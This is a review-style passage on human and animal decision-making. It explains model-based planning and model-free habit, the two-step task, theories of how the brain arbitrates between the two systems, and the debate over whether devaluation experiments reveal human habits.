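The planning weight, w, is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. In this example, the net value of A is 0.75 − 0.37w, and that of B is 0.50 + 0.12w. The preferred choice switches from A to B when w rises above about 0.51, where the two values are equal.

| Planning weight w | Net value of A | Net value of B | Preferred option |
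|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 | B |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | B |

The model does not assume that people always take the better option. If d is the net value of A minus that of B, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where e is about 2.718 and β sets how consistently the person follows the values. The median β among the participants was 5.19. With w at 0.39, this gives a 58% chance of repeating A.

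People also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had been rewarded. The model represents this as a bonus for the previous option, with a median of 0.11. Adding it to A raises the chance of repetition from 58% to 71%, and the favored option then changes only when w passes about 0.73. Researchers can therefore learn little from one decision about whether a person is planning, and they need many trials to estimate w.

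### What people did

The participants' choices showed both patterns. Overall, people were more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a reward, as the model-free theory predicts. But this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a purely model-free learner would ignore. The first effect was reliable in 14 of the 17 people, the second in 10, and both in 7.

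The median planning weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. For the group, the hybrid model fitted much better than a model of either process alone. The evidence that individual participants mixed the two was weaker. On a standard statistical test, the hybrid model clearly improved on pure planning for 14 people but on pure model-free learning for only 5.

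The model applies the same weight, 0.39, on every trial, so each first choice is partly planned and partly based on stored values. The weight is not the percentage of choices that people planned. This resembles Dickinson and Perez's idea that habit and goal pursuit add together in a single lever press. But the data might look much the same if a person planned on some trials and not on others, because the model does not allow the weight to change. The weight applies only to the first choice, because at the second stage there is no later stage to plan for and the two methods give the same answer.

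Before the experiment, Daw and colleagues told the participants that each first-stage option would lead mainly to one second-stage state, and that these probabilities would not change. The participants only had to learn which option went with which state, and they practised on 50 trials with different pictures. Later critics have questioned whether the participants understood the instructions, but if they did, their choices are good evidence that people can use such knowledge to plan. The experiment does not show whether people would have built the same model from experience.

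A low planning weight also does not imply poor performance. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) report simulations in which agents that planned more did not systematically earn more in this task. In a later experiment, they found no correlation between planning and earnings in people either. One reason may be that the planned values of A and B differ by only 0.4 times the difference between the values of X and Y. Since the true chances of reward stay between 0.25 and 0.75, even a perfectly informed planner could never gain more than 0.2 of a reward on a trial by choosing the better option, and would usually gain much less. People had little to lose by relying on stored values, so their behaviour in this task may be weak evidence of how much they would plan if planning earned them more.

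### Planning where researchers expected habit

In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum followed model-free reward prediction errors, but the fit improved when Daw and colleagues allowed the predictions behind the errors to be partly model-based. People whose choices showed more planning also had a larger model-based component in this signal. The researchers had expected the signal to be purely model-free, even in people whose behaviour showed planning.

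This was odd because a planner has no obvious use for such errors. It learns which states follow from which actions and how good each outcome is, so it needs state errors and information about immediate rewards. Planning may help train the model-free process. A person might work out a good choice by planning, store the result, and later repeat the choice without planning again. Computer scientists had already built similar systems. In the Dyna algorithm, for example, an agent uses its model of the world to generate imaginary experience and learns stored values from it.

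If this happens in the brain, an action that looks habitual may result from earlier planning. Evidence that a person no longer plans a choice would therefore not show that planning never shaped it.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Brain scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, which in the striatum may reflect signals from the cortex as well as dopamine, so the planning component could have come from the cortex. The researchers also looked at activity at the start of each trial, when a planning signal should depend on whether the previous transition had been common or rare. They found no such effect in the group as a whole, although it was larger in people who planned more.

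Other parts of the striatum seem to separate the two kinds of value more clearly. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which Wunderlich and colleagues trained people extensively on some choices and had them plan others through a three-step decision tree. Activity in the caudate, which roughly corresponds to the rat's dorsomedial striatum, followed the planned values. Activity in the putamen, the counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, followed the stored values of the well-practised options. This held even when the person chose the option that the other area was tracking. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from single neurons in macaques doing a two-step task. Model-based information was strongest in the caudate and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. Both results fit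 the division that the rat lesions had suggested.

The early imaging studies had fewer than 20 participants each, too few to show much about differences between people. In *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*, Ding, Cockburn and colleagues (2026) scanned 179 people doing a variant of the two-step task. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in judging value, model-based signals were strong in people who planned and weak or absent in those who did not. Model-free signals appeared in everyone, including people whose choices showed little model-free influence. So the brain seems to track stored values even when they have little effect on what a person does.

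The people who did not plan also had impaired state-error signals, in much the same areas that Gläscher and colleagues identified in 2010. Ding and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have struggled to learn an accurate model of the task. If so, they may have relied on stored values because they had no accurate model to plan with.

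## How the brain chooses between habit and planning, 2005 to 2025

Arbitration is the process that determines how much a person's stored values and internal model each control a choice. The main theories disagree about what the brain compares: the uncertainty of the two systems' estimates, the benefit of better information against the time needed to get it, the recent accuracy of each system, or the extra reward from planning against the effort it takes.

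### Using the less uncertain estimate

In the 2005 theory of Daw and colleagues, habit and planning each produce a probability distribution for the value of an action, and the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance. The variance measures ignorance about the chance of reward. A rat that knows a lever produces a reward exactly half the time is not uncertain in this sense, although it cannot predict whether the next press will be rewarded.

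Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one observation about the pellet immediately changes the planned value of every action that leads to it. But in the theory, each step of search adds a little error that practice does not remove. Planned values are therefore more certain than stored values early in training, but can become less certain than them later.

Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. Stored values eventually controlled the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but the planner still controlled going to the tray. Real rats have shown the same difference after long training, although it was statistically significant only when experimenters combined data from healthy rats and rats with brain lesions. The theory also explains why rats with two levers and two foods tend to remain goal-directed. Their experience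 is spread over more actions, so the planner keeps its early advantage.

This rule accounts for accuracy but not effort. It compares two finished estimates, so the brain would have to make a plan to find out whether the plan was worth using.

### Weighing information against delay

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rule that the brain can apply before it plans. They assumed that planning reveals the exact value of an action but takes a fixed time, τ, while habit supplies a rough estimate at once. O'Doherty and colleagues point out that a predator has time to plan while it stalks its prey, but the prey may die if it stops to plan.

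Planning pays only if it changes the choice. It does so when the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or when another action turns out to be better than the apparent favourite. The value of perfect information, VPI, is the average improvement over all the values that the action might have. The agent plans when

VPI > R × τ,

where R is the average reward it has recently received per unit of time. The right-hand side is the reward it can expect to miss while it thinks.

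Suppose a rat's stored values are 0.6 for a lever and 0.5 for a chain. The rat is sure about the chain, but the lever's true value is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. If it is 0.9, the rat gains nothing from planning because it would have pressed the lever anyway. If it is 0.3, planning makes the rat pull the chain and gain 0.2. The value of perfect information (VPI) is the average of these two gains, 0.1. If planning takes two seconds and the rat has been earning 0.03 per second, it gives up 0.06 by planning, which is less than the VPI, so planning is worthwhile. If it has been earning 0.1 per second, it gives up 0.2, so it should press the lever without planning.

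Practice can end planning in this model even if the reward lost by taking time to think stays the same. Once the rat knows that the lever's value is between 0.55 and 0.65, no result of planning could make it choose the chain, so planning has no benefit. In the simulations of Keramati and colleagues, agents with 40 training trials were still planning when the food lost its value, and they changed their behaviour at once. Agents with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and they kept pressing the lever at first. The test provided no food, so the average reward fell. Taking time to think then lost them less reward, and they began to plan again.

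The two theories make different predictions about a rat with two levers that deliver different foods. Keramati and colleagues expect the rat to keep planning if the foods are about equally good, because a small correction to its estimate of either food's value could reverse its choice. If one food is much better, they expect habit to take over. In the 2005 theory, how the foods compare does not affect whether the rat plans or acts from habit.

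The time lost to planning also helps explain why rats hesitate less often at junctions in a maze as they gain experience. People respond more slowly when they have more options, but lose this delay with practice. The model reproduces both the delay and its disappearance, but its delay grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas in people it grows with the logarithm of that number. Keramati and colleagues ran no new experiment, and they made the strong assumption that planning gives perfect answers, when a person with a wrong model of the world can deliberate for a long time and still choose badly.

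### Tracking recent reliability

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, looked for signs in the brain of arbitration between habit and planning. People in a scanner chose left or right twice to move through on-screen rooms, then collected the coins in the last room. In some rounds only coins of one colour were worth money, and that colour could change from round to round, so players had to work out how to reach the right room. In other rounds every coin was worth money, which made habit more useful. The researchers also varied how reliably each choice led to a particular room.

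In their model, the brain chooses between habit and planning based on how accurate each has recently been. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* describes this process and applies the model to obsessive-compulsive disorder. The brain estimates the planner's uncertainty from its state prediction errors, and the uncertainty of the stored values from the size of the reward prediction errors, whether outcomes were better or worse than expected. The process that has recently been more accurate gets more control. For example, if the connections between rooms become erratic, state prediction errors grow and control shifts towards stored values.

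The 2014 model resembles the 2005 rule, but Kool and colleagues note that it sets a single weight for each process instead of choosing between the processes separately for each action. They also note that it includes a bias towards stored values to represent the effort of planning.

The arbitration model matched the players' choices and brain activity better than the alternatives the researchers tested. According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, two regions near the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, appeared to weigh the reliability of habit and planning. Their connection with the posterior putamen, an area active during model-free valuation, changed depending on which process was more reliable. The researchers found no such change in the connections with planning areas. O'Doherty suggested that habit may be the default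 and that the arbitrator enables planning by inhibiting habit. He offered this as a conjecture for later work, and the failure to detect a change in the connections with planning areas is only weak evidence for it.

Brain scans can show that activity in a region correlates with arbitration, but not that the region causes it. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a more direct test, in which researchers applied weak electrical currents to the scalp over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Excitatory and inhibitory currents shifted the balance between habit and planning in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the region, or something close to it, helps set the balance.

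### Planning with a busy mind

Planning also depends on spare attention. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) had people do the two-step task and gave them a second task on some trials. At the start of these trials, participants had to remember two numbers that differed in value and physical size. After learning whether they had won money, they had to say which side of the screen had shown the number with the larger value or the larger size. On these trials, their choices depended strongly on the stored values of actions and showed almost no sign of planning.

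Smittenaar and colleagues got a similar result the same year by using magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for deliberate control. People with more working memory shifted less towards model-free choice under stress.

Practice can stop a second task from interfering with planning. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) had people practice the two-step task before adding the extra load. In two studies, the load then did not impair model-based choice. So planning need not be slow and laborious once a task is familiar, and an experimenter cannot assume that a quick, effortless choice came from habit. Alternatively, people may have stored the results of earlier planning during practice and no longer needed to plan.

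### Planning when it pays

If planning takes effort even for people who can do it well, they should plan more when it earns them more. The original two-step task could not test this well, because planning in it earns almost no extra money. Kool and colleagues designed a version in which planning does earn more.

Each trial of the new task begins on one of two screens. Each screen shows two spaceships, one that always flies to a red planet and one that always flies to a purple planet. The number of points each planet gives changes slowly. Suppose a player takes a ship from the first screen to the red planet and earns a lot. A planner should then prefer the red-planet ship on the second screen. A model-free learner has stored the reward only for the ship it chose, so the reward does not affect its choice on the second screen. Among 184 people who did the new task, those who planned more tended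 to earn more (correlation 0.55). They also planned more than people did in the original task, without anyone telling them to.

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Kool, Gershman and Cushman then varied the stakes. A cue at the start of each trial showed players whether points would be worth the normal amount or five times as much. Among the 98 people who did the new task, the median planning weight rose from 0.65 on low-stakes trials to 0.87 on high-stakes trials. Among the 100 who did the original task, it rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the change was not reliable across participants. People in both tasks did respond to the cue, following their estimated values more consistently when more money was at stake.

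The researchers concluded that people compare what planning and habit earn in a particular task. On this account, a person plans when

(reward from planning − reward from habit) > cost of planning.

Suppose planning normally earns an extra half point, but a person will make the effort only for more than one point. The person will rely on habit. If every reward is multiplied by five, planning earns an extra two and a half points and becomes worth the effort. But if planning earns nothing extra, as in the original task, larger rewards don't make it worthwhile.

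The other theories have trouble explaining the stakes experiments. Multiplying a reward by five does not make either process more certain or more reliable, so the 2005 and 2014 rules do not predict more planning. Keramati and colleagues' rule could explain the result in the new task if people scaled up their stored values along with the stakes. Information would then be worth five times as much, while the average reward per second would hardly change from one trial to the next. But the same reasoning would predict more planning in the original task too, because the theory assumes that planning always finds the right answer.

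The same players planned more in the same task when the reward went up, so they could have planned more when it was lower. A low planning weight can therefore reflect a judgement that planning isn't worth the effort, rather than an inability to plan.

### Learning how much to plan

Deciding whether to think takes thought, and deciding whether that thought is worthwhile would take more. Kool and colleagues suggest that people avoid this regress by learning from experience how well planning and habit have worked in each kind of task. They would then store a value for planning, as for any other action, instead of calculating it afresh each time. If this is right, people may often choose to plan through a process similar to habit.

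Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people learn in this way, using the spaceship task with 140 students. For the first 125 trials, the screen changed from one trial to the next 20% of the time for one group and 80% of the time for the other. Planning is more useful when the screen changes often, because players have to apply what they learned about a planet to a different pair of ships. Nobody told the students about this difference. Both groups then did another 125 trials in which the screen changed half the time.

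In this second phase, the students who were used to frequent changes had a mean planning weight of 0.79, against 0.67 for the others. The difference was moderate in size and significant on a one-sided test. However, when Held and colleagues analysed the choices directly, without the reinforcement learning model, they found no reliable difference between the groups. A similar direct analysis had supported the result of the stakes experiment in the new task. The students also earned no money for their points, so they had little reason to work hard. The result supports the idea that people learn how much to plan, but it needs replication.

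Experiments have given mixed results on whether people plan less when a task is harder. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018), Kool, Gershman and Cushman added an extra stage of choice to some trials while keeping the available rewards the same, and found that people relied more on habit when planning was more demanding. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019), Kim, Park and colleagues found that people planned more as a task became more complex, and fell back on model-free choice only when it was both complex and uncertain. These findings are compatible if complexity makes planning harder but can also make stored values less reliable, with the net effect depending on which change is larger.

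### How habit and planning help each other

Habit and planning can do part of each other's work as well as compete. For example, planning can train stored values, as in the Dyna algorithm, so that later choices need no planning. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), Gershman, Markman and Otto used a four-phase experiment to look for this in people.

The participants first learned that option A led from a starting state to one second-stage state and option B led to another. They then learned that A gave better rewards than B. In the third phase, they began in the second-stage states and learned that the state B led to was better. Finally, they returned to the starting state and chose between A and B again, knowing that only rewards in the starting state now counted.

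Neither a purely model-free learner nor a pure planner would change its choice. The model-free learner would not revise B's value because it had never experienced B followed by the better second-stage state and its new reward. The planner would ignore the second stage because it no longer mattered. But people did shift towards B, as if they had imagined the whole sequence during the third phase and stored the result.

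A demanding second task during the last phase had no effect on participants' choices, which suggests that they had not just forgotten the final instruction and planned as usual. The same task during the third phase weakened the shift, and a short rest before the last phase restored it. The imagining therefore seems to happen before the choice, partly in idle moments. Cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places repeat earlier sequences of activity during rest and sleep. This could be how the brain does it, but Gershman and colleagues' experiment measured only behaviour.

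Habit can also determine what a person plans for. A planner can look for a way to reach any goal, but evaluating every goal it might pursue would take too long. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who has learned that getting interviews is usually a good goal. The journalist seeks interviews out of habit, but needs a different plan to interview a president than to interview a dissident.

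Cushman and Morris tested this idea in 2015. In their task, two options usually led to a blue state and two others to a red one, but any option could occasionally lead to a green state. When people chose a blue option, landed in green and won, they became more likely to choose the other blue option too. Planning would give them no reason to pursue blue again, because the reward came from green, and an ordinary habit would favour only the option they had just chosen. They seem to have stored a value for blue, the goal they had been pursuing, and then used their knowledge of the task to choose how to reach it.

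People can also take their own habits into account when they plan. In *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities*, Moran, Keramati and Dolan (2021) periodically let participants decide which options in a gambling task would pay the most. Participants tended to assign the higher rewards to options they were already inclined to choose by habit. This makes sense if they expected habit to influence their later choices, which suggests that they allowed for that influence when planning.

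### Cutting a search short

A planner can also search a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond them. If it looks k steps ahead along a known route, it estimates

value = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ + stored value after step k,

where each r is the reward it predicts for that step. With k at zero, this is pure habit, and with no limit on k it is pure planning. Chess players often work somewhere between these extremes.

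In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* (2016), Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues tested for this with a three-step version of the two-step task. People's choices looked planned for the second step but model-free for the third, as the formula predicts for a shallow search. Under time pressure, they looked model-free for both steps.

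People can sometimes control the influence of habit even under time pressure. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes an experiment in which people practised a sequence of actions and then had only 600 milliseconds to respond. At least half of them changed how much the practised sequence influenced their choices, depending on whether it helped or hindered their current goal.

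A planner can skip whole branches of a search instead of stopping at the same depth on every branch. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys and colleagues (2012) taught people a maze of six states, with two moves available in each, and asked them to plan sequences of up to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to check one by one. People tended to stop exploring a sequence as soon as it included a large loss. This saved effort, but they did it even when larger gains after the loss made that sequence the best one. People with more symptoms of low mood did it more. Huys and colleagues concluded that this pruning is a reflex, which means that even a deliberate search can include a crude heuristic.

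Practice can also make searches deeper. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares, with roughly 10¹⁶ possible positions. Their model of a player scores positions by simple patterns, searches the most promising continuations first and discards moves that look much worse. The estimated depth of search increased as players gained experience, both in the laboratory and in data from a mobile version with more than a million players.

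The overtrained rats would suggest the opposite, since in them practice tends to replace planning with habit. A rat with one lever needs the same response every time, so it loses nothing by storing that response. But a player in a complicated game keeps meeting new positions, and learned patterns make it easier to see which moves are worth searching. Some machines also combine search with learned policies.

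### How far the pattern extends

Across these experiments, people plan more when planning earns them more and when they have the time and attention for it. The evidence is strongest for the spaceship games and similar games, where researchers can change the rewards or the mental load and watch the same players adjust. But these games are very simple. The experimenters usually explain the available choices and what counts as success, and the players practise the connections between states before they start. They then have about two seconds for each choice, or 1.5 in Held and colleagues' experiment, and play for small sums of money or none.

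In the four-in-a-row game, people also search a much larger space of possibilities, and they search more as they gain skill. But the rules and the goal are fixed, and the researchers infer the depth of search from a model of the moves. Someone deciding whether to change careers has to find out what the options are, and can think about them for months and ask others for advice. None of these experiments measures arbitration over months, so the arbitration rules that fit two-second choices may not describe how people decide which choices are worth thinking about for that long.

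## Doubts about human habits and what drives them, 2009 to 2026

Rats that have pressed a lever for long enough often keep pressing it for food they no longer want, and researchers expected practice to have the same effect on people. They had described many well-practised human behaviours as habits, but nobody had shown that these behaviours persisted once a person stopped wanting their outcome. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty first showed this in 2009, in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*.

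The experiment followed the rat studies closely. Thirty-two people who liked chocolate and corn chips fasted for at least six hours, then lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons for M&Ms and Fritos. An abstract picture on the screen showed which food they could earn, and a diagram showed which button to press. They could press as often as they liked. Each second there was a 10% chance that a reward would become available, and the next press earned it. Tricomi and colleagues chose this interval schedule because it produces habits faster in animals than a ratio schedule does.

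Half the participants did two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half did twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two foods until it stopped being pleasant, and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test in which presses earned nothing. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it about as fast as for the other food. The three-day group's posterior putamen also responded more strongly to the pictures as training went on. The putamen is the human counterpart of the region that rats need for habits.

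So both the behaviour and the anatomy matched the rat results. But the finding came from comparing 16 people with 15. The researchers had excluded one outlier, though the finding was also significant with that person included. Later researchers had trouble replicating it.

### Five attempts to train a habit

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments run between 2011 and 2016 with 304 people in all. Each compared shorter with longer training and then devalued an outcome.

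| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
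| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the pedal experiments, one cue warned of a shock or noise on the left and another warned of one on the right. Pressing the matching pedal in time cancelled it. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist or removed one earphone. People cut their presses of the pedal for that side by about three-quarters or more, and hardly changed their response to the remaining threat. A person with a strong habit should have kept pressing both pedals.

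The coin experiment added time pressure, because people should rely more on habit when hurried. Participants learned by trial and error which key won a coin after each cue, then read that a stock market crash had turned some of the coins into losses. Each cue then appeared for one second, and participants had to respond only to cues for coins that still had value. They were no worse at holding back after cues they had seen 160 times than after cues they had seen 32 times.

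The snack experiments repeated the 2009 procedure outside a scanner. People trained for three days made about five times as many presses in total as people trained for one, yet both groups showed a similar preference for the snack they still wanted. In New York, the one-day group's pressing rate fell from its training level by 0.24 presses per second for the unwanted snack and rose by 0.42 for the other. In the three-day group, the rate fell by 0.40 for the unwanted snack and rose by 0.44 for the other.

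An experiment can miss an effect because it is too small or too crude, so the strength of the evidence matters. In the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if extra training made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it made none. The shock experiment was less informative. The data from the noise experiment slightly favoured an effect of training, but the people who trained the most were no less flexible than those who trained the least.

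Participants kept responding for unwanted outcomes to some extent in all five experiments, especially for snacks. Habit may have caused this, but more practice did not increase this responding. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, ranging from 18 to 254. Another possibility is that healthy people form a habit in the laboratory but easily override it.

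The instructions also differed slightly. In both snack experiments, participants read every day that they need not press for food they did not want. Tricomi and colleagues gave this instruction only on the first day, so their one-day group read it on the day of the test and their three-day group read it two days before the test. This difference alone could have made the one-day group more responsive to devaluation, even if the three-day group had formed no habit.

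In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, extra practice again did not make people less sensitive to outcomes, although it made their responses feel more automatic. People who reported more automaticity also made more habitual slips. There is better evidence of habit outside the laboratory. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale, but in a meeting room the strength of the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate.

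### Rewards that people still wanted

Pool and colleagues, working at several sites, and Gera and colleagues, using a scanner as in the original study, also found that longer training made no difference. They then sorted participants by how much devaluation had changed their pressing, and found little change for most people in both training groups. They concluded that one day of training on the snack task is enough to create habits, so further training adds little.

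Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, proposed that many of these people still wanted the food. Participants who are full know that nobody will make them eat what they earn during the test, and they may want it later. Some may stop eating early because they feel watched, or keep pressing because they are bored. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked kept working for cigarettes, knowing that they would soon want another. Pressing a button for a snack to eat tomorrow is goal-directed, but a devaluation test counts it as a habit.

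To remove these motives, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds worth real money. They analysed data from 107 students, of whom 55 did two blocks of training on one day and 52 did twelve blocks over three days. The students then learned from a message that one of the two treasures would reduce their earnings from then on, so they had no reason to save it up for later.

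Extra training still had no reliable effect on how people responded to devaluation. But this time 71 of the 107 students clearly adapted, and many of the other 36 cut back somewhat. Clear adaptation was also more common after three days of training (40 of 52 students) than after one (31 of 55). If one day had already produced the strongest possible habits, most students in both groups should have kept pressing.

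The students' ratings also support this. The less pleasant they found the devalued treasure compared with the other one, the more they changed their pressing, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the two earlier snack experiments and found correlations of 0.20 for Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 for Gera and colleagues'. Squaring these small correlations suggests that the ratings account for only 4 to 10% of the differences between people. A single rating is a noisy measure of what someone wants, so the true figure may well be higher, but the correlations do not show that weak devaluation explains most of the apparent habits. The better evidence is that apparent habits became less common when money replaced food, although this compares separate experiments, since Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not test a group with snacks.

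The method of sorting people was also faulty. Some students who never pressed for the devalued treasure during the test still counted as insensitive to its loss of value, because they had pressed so little during training that their score could hardly change.

Researchers have found human habits more easily when they give people little time to think. Hardwick and colleagues taught people a response to each of four stimuli, over one session or four days, and then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. People who had to answer almost at once often gave the old response, and did so more after four days of practice than after one session. When people had more time to prepare, this difference disappeared. Luque and colleagues similarly found that people took longer to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value, and that this delay grew with training, but only under time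 pressure.

These results are good evidence that practice builds habits in people and that people can suppress them within about a second. They also help explain the failures to find habits, because someone pressing a key for snacks usually has plenty of time to stop. A person may therefore pass a devaluation test despite having a habit. Failing the test does not prove that a person has a habit either, because they may be pursuing a goal that the experimenter overlooked.

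### Planning with the wrong model

The two-step task needs neither long training nor a change in appetite, so it avoids these problems. Its main evidence for stored values is that people tend to repeat a first choice that ended in a reward, even after a rare transition. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that people who only plan can produce this pattern if they misunderstand the task.

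*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* is the researchers' informal account of how they came across the problem by accident. They had designed a two-step task to study habits, but neither stored values nor planning could explain the results. They suspected that the participants were confused, so they rewrote the instructions as a story in which each event had a physical cause, an idea borrowed from a version of the task for children. To their surprise, the evidence for stored values then disappeared.

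An earlier poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, describes simulated agents that choose purely by planning, but with mistaken beliefs or uneven learning. Some believe that one first-stage symbol is unlucky and halves the value of whatever follows it. Others learn a lot from common transitions (learning rate 0.8) and little from rare ones (0.2). The standard analysis wrongly classifies both kinds as mixtures of planning and model-free learning.

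This can happen when the agent learns at different rates about the two second-stage states, X and Y. Suppose it values both at 0.5. It chooses A, which leads to Y 70% of the time and to X 30% of the time, while B has the reverse odds. If the agent reaches Y and wins, it raises the value of Y to 0.9, and A's planned value becomes 0.16 higher than B's. If it reaches X and wins, it raises the value of X only to 0.6, and B's planned value becomes 0.04 higher than A's. Averaged over the two kinds of transition, a win therefore leaves the agent favouring A by 0.06, and a loss leaves it favouring B by the same amount.

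So the agent tends to repeat rewarded choices as if it had stored a value for A, although it has stored none. With equal learning rates, the effects of common and rare transitions would have cancelled out.

Feher da Silva and Hare gave the story instructions to 45 people, who played a game about either magic carpets or spaceships. The median planning weight was 0.76 for the magic carpet game and 0.79 for the spaceship game. With abstract instructions, the median was 0.39 in the original 2011 experiment and 0.27 in a later experiment with 206 people.

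A weight of 0.79 still leaves some apparent influence of stored values. The spaceship game allowed a further test, because different first-stage displays could mean the same thing. A reward had a similar effect on the next choice whether the display stayed the same or changed to an equivalent one. The effect would have been smaller after a change if stored values had guided the choices. This suggests that the apparent influence came from a slightly wrong model of the game.

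Better instructions do not always have this result. When other researchers gave the magic carpet instructions to 59 students in Madrid, they again found a mixture of planning and model-free choice, and the result changed little when they excluded the six students who had misunderstood something. They gave another 59 students a version in which each option always appeared in the same place, so that choosing it always took the same movement. In this version, reward had a somewhat larger effect on whether people repeated a choice, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test, and the planning weight hardly changed. Misunderstanding therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent model-free influence in the original task, but perhaps not all of it.

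The opposite mistake is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that fairly small changes to the task can make a purely model-free agent look like a planner. Researchers often adapt the task, so they have to work out again what each kind of agent would do in their version.

Even if the planning weight is accurate, the model-free part of it may not measure habit. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies that gave people both a two-step task and a devaluation test. People who planned more in the two-step task also adjusted more when an outcome lost its value. But the strength of people's model-free learning was unrelated to how they did in the devaluation test. This may be because devaluation tests are bad at detecting human habits, or because habit and model-free learning are different things.

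### Habits as repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued for a difference of this kind in *Habits without values* (2019). In their theory, an action becomes a habit because the animal has often taken it in that situation, whether or not it was rewarded. Each time the animal acts, the strength of every available action changes by the rule

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[c − H(s, a)].

Here H(s, a) is the habit strength of action a in situation s, and α is a learning rate. The number c is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the others. For an action that ends the episode, the model-free rule has the same form, with the stored value Q(s, a) in place of H(s, a) and the reward r in place of c.

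Suppose a rat's lever press has a stored value of 0.5 and a habit strength of 0.8, and both learning rates are 0.5. If the rat presses and gets nothing, the stored value falls to 0.25, but the habit strength rises to 0.9. If the press earns a pellet worth 1, the stored value rises to 0.75, and the habit strength still rises to 0.9.

Outcome devaluation in a test without food cannot distinguish model-free learning from the repetition rule, but their predictions differ once pressing delivers the unwanted food. Model-free learning eventually stops the pressing by itself, whereas under the repetition rule each press strengthens the habit, and the rat stops only if another process makes it do something else. Reward size also affects a stored value directly, but it affects a repetition habit only by changing how often the animal chooses the action.

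The repetition rule can also explain why people tend to repeat choices regardless of reward. If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right, the small bonus that Daw and colleagues gave the previous choice in their two-step model may have been the best measure of habit in the experiment.

An animal that only repeated itself would find food only by luck, because it would settle into whatever it happened to do first. In the theory, goal-directed control finds the good action, and habit comes to repeat it. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, simulate an agent with two actions. For 1,000 trials, action A pays off half the time and action B never does, and then the payoffs swap. The goal-directed process soon learns that B is now better, but the habit favours A for a long time and shifts towards B only after the agent has been choosing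 B consistently.

Miller and colleagues would also separate model-free learning from habit and group it with model-based planning in a single goal-directed system that works with values. Their main reason is that brain scans have tended to find model-free and model-based signals in the same areas, mostly ones that animals need for goal-directed behaviour. Their proposal would explain the signals in the ventral striatum that surprised Daw and colleagues in 2011. But Miller and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as the separate signals that Wunderlich and colleagues found in the caudate and the putamen.

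Classifying model-free learning as goal-directed also creates a problem, because an agent that relies on stored values fails the usual test of goal-directed action. It may be clearer to distinguish at least three processes: planning, learning from reward without a model, and repetition.

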